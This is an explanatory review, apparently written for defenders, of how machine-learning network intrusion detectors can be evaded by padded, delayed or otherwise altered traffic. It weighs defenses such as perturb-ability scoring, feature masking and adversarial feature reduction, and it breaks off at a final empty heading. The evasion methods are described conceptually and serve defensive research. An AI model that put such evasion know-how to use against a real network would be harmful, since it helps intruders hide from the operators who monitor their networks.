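# Defending machine-learning network intrusion detectors against evasion by altered traffic

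## How learned detectors read traffic, and what an attacker can change

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Older systems rely on signatures, which are patterns that experts write by hand for known attacks. Learned systems score new traffic with a statistical model trained on recorded traffic, so they can catch variants that no signature covers. According to Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, many learned systems ignore the contents of packets because encryption hides them and inspecting every packet takes too much computation. These systems use summaries instead, such as how long a conversation lasted and how many bytes it carried.

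Summaries of packet sizes and timing reveal some attacks better than others. Password guessing, scanning and flooding depend on repetition or volume, and Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, expect detectors that use such summaries to catch them. But a single malicious database query barely affects packet sizes and timing. Attackers also choose when to send their packets and how large to make them, so a slower or padded version of an attack may score as ordinary traffic. Researchers call disguising an attack this way evasion. How well a defense can work against it depends on which of the detector's measurements an attacker can change.

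### From packets to an alarm

A program guessing passwords against a server's remote-login service might try three passwords in one connection, fail and disconnect. Suppose this takes six seconds, during which the program (the client) sends 14 packets totalling 2,100 bytes and the server sends back 12 packets totalling 3,000 bytes.

A sensor copies packets as they pass, and an extraction program sorts them into flows. A flow holds all the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. The program matches these packets by their two addresses, two port numbers and protocol, with source and destination swapped in replies. Trammell and Boschi (2008), in *Bidirectional Flow Export Using IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX)*, define a standard format for two-way flow records. Each record keeps separate values for packets from the flow's source (the forward direction) and packets sent back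 to it (the reverse direction). Most of the intrusion-detection literature calls the reverse direction backward. Ideally the source is the side that opened the connection, here the guessing program.

An extraction program often has to guess which side opened the connection, usually by taking the sender of the first packet it observes. This guess can be wrong because many programs close a record once a connection has run for a fixed time (the active timeout) and count the remaining packets as a new flow. If the server sends the first packet of the new flow, its packets are recorded as forward traffic. CICFlowMeter, the tool behind much of the research data, also takes direction from the first packet and computes more than 80 statistics per flow, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) mentions a timing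 flaw that altered source and destination in the tool's output, and *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the patched tool lacks a standard active timeout. When direction is wrong, a defense that assumes attackers can't control backward values can end up relying on the attacker's own packets.

The flow record then becomes a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model takes as input. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, kept 82 numeric features and removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which can reveal which flows are attacks in a recorded dataset. For the login session, the list would include a duration of 6 seconds, 14 forward packets with a mean size of 150 bytes, 12 backward packets with a mean size of 250 bytes, and a rate of 850 bytes per second. The model turns the list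 into a score, and a score above a threshold chosen by the defender raises an alarm. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of benign validation flows, so about one benign flow in a hundred would trigger an alarm.

Some detectors do not need a complete flow. Kitsune, which Han and colleagues attacked, computes a feature vector for every packet from running statistics on the sizes, counts and timing of recent packets. It keeps these statistics over several time windows, giving older packets gradually less weight.

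### Which side produces which feature

The login session shows how unevenly the two sides contribute.

| Kind of feature | In the login session | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward counts and sizes | 14 packets, 150 bytes on average | The client, so the attacker |
| Forward timing | Gaps between the client's packets | The client, which must still wait for the server's prompts |
| Backward counts and sizes | 12 packets, 250 bytes on average | The server, in answer to the client |
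| Backward timing | Gaps between the server's packets | The server and the network, but replies follow requests |
| Whole-flow values | 6 seconds, 850 bytes per second | Both sides together |
| Protocol fields and flags | The protocol number, the markers that open and close a connection | The protocol's rules; a wrong value can break the connection |
| Cross-connection values | Logins from the same address in the past minute | The attacker's pace, plus any other traffic the feature counts |

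Zaro let the simulated attacker choose the number, size and timing of its own packets, but treated the victim's replies and the protocol's own fields as fixed. Under this rule, the attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, including the forward statistics, the duration and the whole-flow sizes and rates. The whole-flow values depend partly on the victim's replies, so including them makes the simulated attacker somewhat stronger than a real one.

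elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, where they rate each feature from 0 to 1 by how easily real traffic can change it, treat backward and cross-connection features as inaccessible. That seems too strong as a general rule. A server answers what the client asks, so a client that tries one password per connection gets fewer packets back than a client that tries three. And where malware on an infected machine calls a server that the attacker also runs, the attacker produces both directions.

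### Editing numbers and editing packets

Researchers can test a detector against evasion in two ways. A feature-space attack edits the feature vector directly. A traffic-space attack (many papers call it a problem-space attack) changes the packets and recomputes the features. Traffic-space attacks are harder to carry out but much closer to what an intruder can do, since an intruder would have to break into the detector to edit its feature vector.

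Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define the difference precisely, with Android malware as their test case. Let *z* be the original object, here the traffic, *φ* the feature extraction, and *x* = *φ*(*z*) the feature vector. A feature-space attack looks for a change *δ* such that the classifier labels *x* + *δ* benign. A traffic-space attack looks for a sequence of real modifications *T* such that the classifier labels *φ*(*T*(*z*)) benign. Converting *x* + *δ* back to packets is the inverse feature-mapping problem, which has no general solution for network traffic. Many packet sequences share one vector. For example, the client's 14 packets have a mean size of 150 bytes regardless of which ones are large. Other vectors match no packet sequence. The extraction is also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot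 follow the gradient of the model's score back through it to find out which packet to alter.

Suppose the attacker wants the login session to last 12 seconds. In feature space, that takes one edit. With real packets, the client has to pause between guesses, which changes other features too. The byte rate falls from 850 to 425 bytes per second, and the packet rate falls from 4.3 to about 2.2 per second. The forward gaps grow, and so do the backward gaps, because the server has nothing to answer during the pauses. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They can raise or lower the detector's score, so a pause that helps the attacker on one feature may hurt on others.

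Zaro measured how often direct edits break these ties. Eight arithmetic identities, such as bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration, held for every clean test flow. After feature-space attacks, between 74% and 93% of the edited flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and its budget. These impossible flows barely exaggerated the danger, because the attacks remained almost as effective when Zaro recomputed the dependent values after every step. Under a large-budget attack, one small neural network's detection rate fell to 18.7% without the correction and to 20.7% with it. Consistent arithmetic is still a weak test, as Zaro acknowledges, because a vector can satisfy all eight identities even if no packet sequence could produce it.

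The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack: it uses only modifications the attacker can make, keeps the original meaning, looks plausible on inspection, and survives preprocessing that involves no machine learning. In the login example, the server must still receive and check each guess, and the changes must not cause a device along the way to discard the packets. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy object that existing traffic-space studies do not check whether the attack still works. The study by Han and colleagues is at least a partial exception. They replayed original and altered traffic for six attacks in a simulated network and compared the outcomes. For example, a scan that had found eight open devices had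 to find the same eight. The end effect stayed the same in all six cases, although the flooding attacks lost some bandwidth. Laboratory replay is a weaker test than a live intrusion, but it rules out the most basic failure, in which traffic evades the detector because it no longer attacks anything.

### What the attacker knows, changes, observes and pays

A threat model states what a defense assumes about the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe five powers an attacker may have: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and the depth at which the attacker manipulates traffic. The first three mostly concern knowledge, so they can be combined into one of four questions to ask of any experiment: what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets, how deeply the attacker can manipulate traffic, and what resources the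 attack takes.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model: everything (white-box), part of it (gray-box) or nothing (black-box). Apruzzese and colleagues consider full knowledge unlikely, since the detector usually sits on one of the best-protected machines in the network, but they think it reasonable to assume that an expert can guess some of the features. Han and colleagues measured how much knowing the features helps. When their simulated attacker knew all of Kitsune's features, 99% of the previously detected botnet traffic and 98% of the port-scan traffic escaped detection. When it knew none of them, 83% and 36% escaped. Keeping the features secret therefore helped much more against the port scan than against the botnet.

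Han and colleagues allowed changes only to traffic from machines under the attacker's control. The attacker could delay packets and add new ones, but could not delete or reorder the originals.

An attacker can usually observe very little of a detector's response, because alarms go to the administrators. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions: a system that automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, access to the detector's logs, and a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test in private. They rate the last two as unlikely or expensive. An attacker without feedback can still train a surrogate model to imitate the detector and hope for transfer, which means that traffic that evades the surrogate also evades the original. Han and colleagues did this without querying their targets.

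Delays slow the attack down, and extra packets use bandwidth and may attract attention. Han and colleagues limited both. Their looser limits let the altered traffic take up to five times as long as the original and include up to 50% more packets, so the six-second login session could run to 30 seconds. Their tighter limits allowed twice the time and 20% more packets. Evasion rates were usually 20 to 30% higher under the looser limits. Even so, only 56% of the detected traffic in one flooding attack escaped Kitsune, because its features were too different from those of benign traffic to be made similar enough within the limits.

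Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. Researchers who test a defense often assume a stronger attacker. The strongest is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack against it. They do this because a defense that works only while it is secret offers little protection.

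### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Four measures recur in the experiments. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious flows that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real attack. Attack success rate is the share of malicious samples that an alteration turns from detected to undetected.

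A detector's precision depends heavily on how much benign traffic there is. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious flows and has a false-positive rate of 1%. With 100,000 benign flows, it raises 1,000 false alarms and its precision is 47%. With only 1,000 benign flows, it raises 10 false alarms and its precision is 99%. Test sets often resemble the second case. In the botnet test of Han and colleagues, 8,079 of the 10,000 packets were malicious, a far higher proportion than there should ever be on an office network.

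Attack success rates have a similar trap in the denominator. Of the same 1,000 malicious flows, the detector misses 100 before the attacker does anything. Suppose that the attacker then alters the traffic, that the detector misses another 180, and that it still misses the first 100. Three figures describe this one result:

- 28%, if one counts every malicious flow that goes undetected after the alteration (280 of 1,000);
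- 18%, if one counts only the newly missed flows among all malicious flows (180 of 1,000);
- 20%, if one counts the newly missed flows among those the detector had caught (180 of 900).

Han and colleagues report evasion as a share of the traffic that the detector originally caught, as in the 20% figure. Zaro reports the detection rate that remains after alteration, which would be 72% here. The choice of measure makes little difference when a detector starts out near 100%, as Zaro's did, but it matters a lot for weak detectors. One model that Han and colleagues tested, a logistic regression on CICFlowMeter features, caught 73% of the malicious traffic in a flooding attack, and 37% of the traffic it had caught escaped after alteration. As shares of all the malicious traffic, about 27% was newly missed and about 54% went undetected in total.

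### The recorded traffic behind the experiments

Nearly all of these measurements come from a handful of public datasets, and some of the most popular have known defects. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users of the two Canadian collections below reported duplicated packets, badly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps and wrong labels, and other researchers then repaired or rewrote the extraction tool and released corrected versions. Even in a corrected release of the 2017 data, Zaro removed 384,774 of 2,099,971 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. Duplicates inflate scores when copies of one flow appear in both the training and test sets.

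- NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of the KDD99 competition data, which goes back to traffic that a US defense project simulated in 1998; Apruzzese and colleagues call KDD99 outdated.
- UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, has features that come from the tools Argus and Bro (now Zeek), as *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) explains.
- CIC-IDS2017 covers 40 hours of traffic over five days on a test network, with staged attacks that include password guessing.
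- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats a similar scenario a year later with hundreds of hosts on Amazon's cloud.
- The Kitsune captures come from a video-surveillance network that its researchers attacked themselves.
- The MCFP captures, from the Malware Capture Facility Project in Prague, record the traffic of real malware on infected machines.

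## Choosing features the attacker cannot cheaply change

An attacker controls some of a detector's inputs much more than others, so a defender can build the detector from the inputs that are hard to change. This doesn't require a new kind of model or a prediction of which attack will come. The share of changeable inputs seems to matter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review of 61 studies, Alatwi and Morisset (2021) describe an experiment in which Martins and colleagues ran four standard attacks against six kinds of detector. The attacks lowered the average AUC (the probability that a detector scores a random malicious flow above a random benign one) by 13% on NSL-KDD and by 40% on CIC-IDS2017. Alatwi and Morisset attribute the difference to the larger portion of modifiable features in CIC-IDS2017.

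Ordinary feature selection methods look for the subset of features that gives the best accuracy, or some stand-in for accuracy, without considering how the classifier will perform under attack, as *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) points out. Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) reports that a model trained only on non-robust features, roughly those that help a classifier but that an attacker can exploit, still reached high accuracy regardless of how many it used. When the researchers removed these features step by step and repeated the attack after each step, the attack barely succeeded once all of them were gone.

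Researchers disagree about which features an attacker can change. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) treats 23 of 29 features as changeable in a version of UNSW-NB15 built from NetFlow, a common format for flow records. Dropping them all would leave six, including codes such as the protocol number. Zaro's rule leaves 40 of 82. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) has a middle category for statistics that an attacker can influence only by repeating some behavior across many flows. It also counts totals of the source's TCP flags as directly controllable, whereas Zaro left all TCP flags unchanged. A graded score can express such differences better than a yes-or-no rule.

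### Scoring how easily a feature moves

elShehaby and Matrawy's perturb-ability score is 0 for a feature that an attacker cannot change through real traffic without breaking the connection or the attack, and approaches 1 for a feature the attacker can change freely. It has five components.

| Component | What lowers it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The feature identifies the protocol, an address or port, or the service or state of the connection | 0 if so, otherwise 1 |
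| Range | The feature takes few distinct values | 0 for a constant, 0.5 for two values, rising in a straight line to 1 at 255 values or more |
| Correlation | Other features move together with it | 0.5 + 0.5/2^*c*, where *c* is the number of correlated features |
| Access | The feature describes backward or cross-connection traffic | 0 if no forward feature correlates with it, 0.5 if several do, 1 if it correlates highly with one; 1 for all other features |
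| Whole flow | A change requires altering packets throughout the flow, as with a mean or standard deviation | 0.5 if so, otherwise 1 |

The function component covers cases like the destination port in the password-guessing session. If the client contacts a different port, no login service answers and the attack fails.

The range component is based on a comparison with images. A pixel channel has about 255 possible values, so an attacker has many ways to change it, while a feature with two values can be changed in only one way. In image attacks, the range usually doesn't matter because the changes must be too small for a person to notice. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that network attackers can make large changes as long as the attack still works, so a feature with few values does restrict them.

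The correlation component accounts for the side effects of changing a feature. Suppose the model would score the login session as more benign if it lasted longer and if the gaps between packets were shorter. The attacker can't easily do both. elShehaby and Matrawy reason that with one correlated feature there is an even chance that the two desired changes are compatible, and that each further correlated feature halves this chance. They don't let the component fall below 0.5 because an attacker who adds bytes or delays without consulting the model isn't trying to move features in particular directions. They count correlations in the dataset, so the same feature can score differently in two datasets.

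The access component allows for exceptions to the general rule that attackers cannot change backward features. In the login session, the server sent 12 packets in answer to the client's 14. If the two counts are correlated across the dataset, the backward count scores 1, the maximum. It scores 0 only if no forward feature correlates with it. But a correlation in recorded traffic is only a rough sign of what an attacker could make the server do.

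The score is the geometric mean of the five components, which is the fifth root of their product:

*S* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅)^(1/5)

With an average, a destination port with no correlated features would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8, which would make it look easy to change. With a product, a single 0 makes the score 0. The fifth root keeps the reduction from a component of 0.5 small. If the other components are 1, one component at 0.5 gives a score of 0.87, and two give 0.76.

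elShehaby and Matrawy call a feature low if it scores exactly 0, high if it scores 0.87 or more, and medium in between. The upper cut-off is 0.5^(1/5), so a high feature can have at most one component as low as 0.5. Two features of the login session show how this works, if each correlates with two others.

| | Longest gap between forward packets | Mean forward packet size |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 | 1 |
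| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Access | 1 | 1 |
| Whole flow | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| Score | 0.625^(1/5) ≈ 0.91 | 0.3125^(1/5) ≈ 0.79 |
| Class | High | Medium |

The classes are coarser than the scale suggests, because no score falls between 0 and 0.57. A feature that the attacker can change at all scores above 0.57 even when every other component is at its minimum. Correlation alone also cannot take a forward feature out of the high class. The longest gap would still score 0.87 if fifty other features moved with it. For forward features with many possible values, the line between high and medium therefore depends mostly on the whole-flow component. The reasoning behind that component is questionable, because an attacker can shift a mean without touching the rest of the flow. The 14 forward packets in the login session total 2,100 bytes,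 and adding 700 bytes to one of them raises the mean from 150 to 200.

In UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 features score 0, 4 score medium and 18 score high. In a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of the 88 features score 0, 19 score medium and 31 score high. elShehaby and Matrawy also read eight papers on traffic-space attacks and listed the features that each attack would alter. Most scored high. The gaps between forward packets and the sizes of forward packets and payloads came up repeatedly. Because the list is based on their own reading, it shows that the score agrees with expert judgment, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

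### Dropping and masking

A defender can apply the score in three ways. The simplest is to drop the features that score too high and train on the rest. Alternatively, the defender can mask them, which means overwriting them with a neutral value so that the input keeps its length:

*x*ᵢ′ = *ν*ᵢ if *S*ᵢ ≥ *τ*, and *x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ otherwise

Here *τ* is the chosen cut-off and *ν*ᵢ is the neutral value, typically the mean or median of feature *i* in the training data. Masking features during both training and inference has nearly the same effect as dropping them, because the model never receives their real values, but the defender does not have to redesign the model's input. Masking only at inference requires no retraining, so a defender can apply it to a running detector in seconds and change the list of masked features at any time. However, the model then no longer receives inputs it learned to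 rely on.

elShehaby and Matrawy tried all three on four kinds of model. The table shows two of them, a random forest of 100 decision trees and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up the features with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold. The figures are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. In every defended version the model used only features that score 0.

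| Dataset and model | All features | Dropped | Masked in training and use | Masked in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.941 |
| UNSW-NB15, SVM | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, random forest | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, SVM | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| MCFP, random forest | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
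| MCFP, SVM | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.442 |

Dropping the features, or masking them during both training and use, barely reduced performance. False alarms barely changed either. For the random forest on UNSW-NB15, the accuracy, precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 1.2% both before and after dropping. Masking only during use raises the implied rate to about 1.8%, which means roughly 650 extra false alarms per 100,000 benign flows, although the F1 score fell by only 0.02.

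elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that researchers may be using more features than they need. The SVM on UNSW-NB15 supports this in an odd way: its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were the same to four decimal places with all the features as with only those that score 0. Apparently a few low-scoring features already decided nearly every flow, which makes it important that those few really are beyond an attacker's reach. Some of the low-scoring inputs were also derived from addresses and ports. elShehaby and Matrawy replaced the destination address with its geographic region and the port number with the application that uses it. They accept that a model can learn false associations from raw addresses, and they hoped that the region would be a more meaningful signal. For the MCFP experiments they left addresses out.

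The SVM on MCFP is the exception to the small losses. When features were masked only during detection, not training, its recall fell from 0.997 to 0.306, so it missed about 69% of the malicious traffic. Its accuracy was still 87% because most of the traffic was benign. A linear SVM could easily fail this way. If a feature with a large weight helps push malicious flows over the threshold, fixing that feature at its median removes its contribution from every flow, while the threshold stays the same.

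elShehaby and Matrawy partly repaired this SVM with a combination of reweighted classes, other masking values, recalibrated probabilities and a new threshold. Its F1 on malicious traffic rose to 0.82, still well short of the original 0.985. They also give a weighted average of 0.93, but this includes the F1 on benign traffic, which is the easier and larger class. The repair takes away some of the appeal of masking a running detector, too, since calibration and a new threshold need labeled traffic and reweighting the classes normally means training the model again.

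### Where the 0% comes from

elShehaby and Matrawy first tested the defenses with a traffic-space attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that adds a small number of random bytes to packets. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and never queries it, and elShehaby and Matrawy consider the attack one of the most practical in the literature. They applied it to the MCFP captures and recomputed the features. Without a defense, the attack succeeded against the SVM on 22.5% of the TCP samples and 39.4% of the UDP samples, and against a convolutional neural network on 38.4% of the UDP samples. It never succeeded against the random forest or the other neural network. With any of the three defenses, the success rate was 0% for every model.

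They then tried two stronger feature-space attacks on UNSW-NB15, using versions that Alhussien and colleagues had constrained to keep the altered features within valid ranges and preserve their dependencies on each other. ZOO, which estimates the model's gradient from repeated queries, targeted an ensemble of decision trees. C&W (Carlini and Wagner), which computes the gradient from full knowledge of the model, targeted a neural network. Out of 4,533 samples each, ZOO succeeded on 897 (19.79%) and C&W on 2,706 (59.70%). With masking in use only, both rates fell to 0%, and the F1 scores on unaltered traffic stayed above 0.99.

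These zeros are nearly guaranteed by construction. If an attack changes only features that the defender masks, the mask overwrites every change, so the model receives the same input for the altered flow as for the original and gives the same answer. This holds for any model and for changes of any size. Features that known attacks alter get high scores, and the defender masks the features with high scores, so known attacks alter features that no longer affect the model's answer.

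The padding experiment is still somewhat informative, because padding real packets can have side effects, and evidently none of them changed the low-scoring features enough to change a decision. But the experiment altered recorded traffic, where the other side's packets stay the same no matter what the attacker sends. It therefore could not show whether a live server would have answered the padded packets differently.

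The meaning of the ZOO and C&W results depends on whether the attacks were run against the masked model. In an appendix, elShehaby and Matrawy list the attack settings and describe the models under attack, the two original models that Alhussien and colleagues trained. They do not mention running either attack again after masking. If they reused the first batch of altered samples, the result shows that the attacks fail when the attacker does not know about the mask. An attacker who did know would look for changes among the unmasked features.

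That attacker's success depends on the constraints. If the features that Alhussien and colleagues allow an attack to change are all masked, no allowed attack can affect the detector, and the 0% rate is correct. If some of them are not masked, the rate could be anything. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a defense that withstands constrained feature-space attacks also withstands traffic-space attacks, since real traffic is subject to even more restrictions. That follows if the defense withstands every attack the constraints allow, but not if it has only withstood one fixed batch of samples.

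Sheatsley and colleagues found that attackers who could change just five randomly chosen features still succeeded half the time, which suggests that shrinking the list of changeable features may not help much. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that they remove features because attackers can change them, not to shorten the list, and that an attacker would probably be left with fewer than five. That is plausible for UNSW-NB15, which has four medium features, but in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 a defender who drops only the high features leaves 19 medium ones in the model.

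The collapsed SVM's 0% attack success rate is also misleading, because the rate excludes traffic that the detector already misses without an attack. The masked SVM missed 69% of the malicious traffic with no attack, which is far worse than the undefended SVM's miss rate of about 40% on UDP samples under attack.

### Letting a simulated attack choose the features

Han and colleagues also remove features, but they let an attack select them. They call the method adversarial feature reduction. The defender runs the traffic-space attack against the detector and records how far each feature moved. In this attack, every malicious feature vector has a target, a nearby vector that a surrogate model considers benign, and the attacker alters the traffic to get as close to the target as possible. For each feature, the defender computes the share of the distance that the altered traffic covered:

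*r* = 1 − (distance to the target after the alteration)/(distance before it)

If a feature starts at 150, its target is 250, and the altered traffic brings it to 240, then *r* is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. For each altered sample, the defender subtracts *r* from the feature's robustness score if the sample went from detected to undetected, and adds 1 − *r* otherwise. Dividing the total by the number of samples gives a score between −1 and 1, with low scores for the features that the attack exploited most.

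If eight of ten samples escape detection, a feature that moves 90% of the way to its target every time scores (−0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2)/10 = −0.7, while one that moves only 10% of the way each time scores (−0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2)/10 = +0.1. The defender deletes the lowest-scoring features and trains the detector on the rest.

Removing only the features an attack exploits most suits a detector like Kitsune. An attacker can influence most of its running statistics to some degree, so a defender who dropped every feature an attacker can change would probably have little left to detect with. Kitsune also divides its features into groups and feeds each group to its own small neural network. Han and colleagues found that the 10% of features their attack exploited most were spread across more than half of these groups, so removing a modest number of features can protect much of the model from the attack.

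They compared three defenses on Kitsune with all six of their attacks:

- Adversarial feature reduction kept the 80% of the features with the best robustness scores.
- Ordinary feature selection also kept 80%, using Lasso, a regression method that favors features useful for prediction and discards the others.
- Adversarial training retrained the model on 80% of the altered feature vectors, labeled as malicious, and kept the remaining 20% for testing.

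Han and colleagues report that adversarial feature reduction worked best, cutting the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases. Lasso worked better in some cases than in others, and they take its successes as a sign that fewer features make it harder for an attacker to move the whole vector. Adversarial training had a small and unstable effect. They think this is because training on altered vectors makes suitable targets harder to find but leaves in place the features the attacker can exploit when altering the traffic.

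Cutting evasion by just over half could still leave nearly half of the malicious packets undetected, because before the defense, more than 97% of the traffic that would otherwise have been detected escaped in three of the six attacks. Han and colleagues also tested the defense with the same attack they had used to select the features. An attacker with a different method might exploit features that the simulated attack changed very little.

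The effect on false alarms is hard to judge. Han and colleagues say that F1 changed by no more than 5% in either direction, which they consider quite small. But suppose a detector's recall stays at 0.95 while its precision drops from 0.95 to 0.86. Its F1 falls by about 5%, from 0.95 to 0.90, but the number of false alarms per 100 correct alarms rises from about 5 to about 16.

Other researchers have used attacks in feature space, which are much easier to run, to choose features. Alatwi and Morisset describe a study by McCarthy and colleagues, who attacked a detector for flooding traffic from CIC-IDS2017 with FGSM, a method that moves every feature one step in the direction that most increases the model's error. The detector was most accurate on clean traffic when it used most of the features, but its accuracy under attack then rarely exceeded 60%. Each added feature gave the attack another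 dimension to change, and the changes needed to fool the detector tended to shrink. McCarthy and colleagues then used recursive feature elimination to remove the features that FGSM had changed the most, and retrained the detector. Its accuracy on the FGSM samples rose to 86.86%, with no loss of accuracy on clean traffic.

That figure is harder to dismiss than a 0% success rate, because FGSM changes every feature, so it was presumably still attacking the remaining ones. But FGSM does not account for what a packet can carry, so it may have singled out features that no real attacker could change and spared others that are easy to change.

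A defender can also shrink the input by combining features instead of selecting them. In another study that the review covers, AbouKhamis and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace the UNSW-NB15 features with a smaller number of weighted sums. Evasion rates against their adversarially trained models fell to about a third. But each sum can include features that the attacker controls, so the attacker may still influence every input to the model.

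### What the discarded features were worth

Alatwi and Morisset conclude that feature reduction makes detectors worse at catching unaltered attacks. The near-zero losses of elShehaby and Matrawy seem to contradict this, as does the result of McCarthy and colleagues. The loss was substantial in an experiment by another team led by Apruzzese, also in the review. The team trained three models on CTU-13, a set of botnet captures from 2011, and attacked them by adding random amounts to three features: the duration, the number of bytes and the number of packets. Recall dropped from 0.93–0.97 to 0.31–0.34. Adversarial retraining raised it to 0.49–0.60, and removing the three features raised it to between 0.76, for a neural network, and 0.89, for a random forest.

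Removal was clearly the better defense here. But once the three features are gone, this attack cannot affect the model, so 0.76 and 0.89 should also be the recall on unaltered traffic. The random forest started at 0.97, so the defense lowered its recall by about 8 points even when no one was trying to evade it. The neural network lost at least 17 points. Whether the defense is worth that loss depends on how often attackers alter their traffic, which the experiments don't measure.

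The loss also depends on when the detector has to decide. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) tested a recurrent neural network, which reads a flow packet by packet and can give a verdict after each one. The researchers removed the manipulable features, packet size and the time between packets, either in both directions or only in the direction from the attacker to the victim. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy over whole flows fell from 99.7% to 99.3%, so errors more than doubled, from three to seven per thousand flows. Accuracy on individual packets was lower, at 98% with the features removed in one direction and 96.7% with them removed in both. A detector needs these early verdicts to stop an intrusion in progress.

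Both versions resisted altered traffic completely, except when the researchers removed the features in only one direction. Botnets could then still evade the detector, because their operators produce the traffic in both directions.

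## When supposedly safe features fail

Attacks other than botnets can also let one intruder write the packets in both directions. For example, an intruder may guess a password on the victim's server, then install malware that connects out to the intruder's own machine. The same detector usually has to classify both connections using a single list of features. A backward feature that is hard to change in the first connection can be entirely under the intruder's control in the second.

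### The same feature in two attacks

In the password-guessing session, the victim's server writes the replies. In command-and-control traffic, malware on an infected machine contacts the attacker's server and waits for instructions. The malware is the client, so the forward features describe its requests and the backward features describe the replies from the attacker's server.

| Feature | Guessing passwords on the victim's server | Malware calling the attacker's server |
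|---|---|---|
| Destination address | Fixed, because it is the target | The attacker's choice |
| Destination port | Fixed, because the login service answers there | Any port that the victim's firewall lets out |
| Backward counts and sizes | The server's software decides, in answer to the client | The attacker can pad or split the replies |
| Backward timing | The server and the network, once the client has asked | The attacker can add delay but cannot beat the network's travel time |
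| Backward flags and window size | The server's operating system | The attacker's operating system, within TCP's rules |
| Recent connections to the same server | Include other people's logins | Only the malware's, if nobody else uses the server |

The perturb-ability score for destination port is 0 because contacting a different port would break the attack. That is true when the attack targets a login service, but a botnet operator sets the port at both ends and can change it.

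Unrelated traffic from other users helps the defender only in some of these cases. Han and colleagues found that it could disturb their altered features only where a detector groups packets by destination, and Kitsune has no features that depend on the destination alone. Even with such a detector, an attacker's private server receives no unrelated traffic.

In data theft, the number of bytes uploaded is the one quantity the attacker cannot reduce very far, because the stolen files have to leave the network and compression can shrink them only so much. The attacker can still spread the upload over many connections and hide the imbalance between the two directions. If malware uploads 10 megabytes and receives 0.2, the ratio is 50 to 1. If the attacker's server returns another 9.8 megabytes of filler, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, but the flow now carries 20 megabytes. A thief who uploads to a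 commercial storage service cannot add filler this way, because the service controls the replies, but the traffic then goes to an address that many employees also use.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated an attacker who controls both the infected machine and the command server, which can send junk to increase incoming bytes. They trained a separate random forest on 20 flow features for each of six botnet families in CTU-13. They then increased the duration, packet count, outgoing bytes and incoming bytes of the malicious flows, singly and in every combination, using nine step sizes of up to 120 seconds, 100 packets and 1,024 bytes in each direction. Average recall fell from 0.968 to 0.257. The researchers edited flow records and recomputed dependent values such as bytes per second, but they sent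 no packets. In real traffic, another 1,024 incoming bytes may need another packet, which editing the byte count alone doesn't add.

Other tests leave out attackers who can change the server's replies. Zaro kept those replies fixed for every attack family, including the botnet. Under that rule, an exact search showed that for at least 98.8% of the attack flows, no permitted change could evade a random forest, even at the largest budget. Zaro suspects, but did not check, that the forest is hard to evade because many of its splits use backward features and TCP flags. If so, the result is weak evidence about botnet flows, because botnet operators can change the replies. The padding test by elShehaby and Matrawy has a similar gap, since it also kept replies fixed although much of the malware in its captures presumably communicated with its operators' servers.

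### A changed request changes the reply

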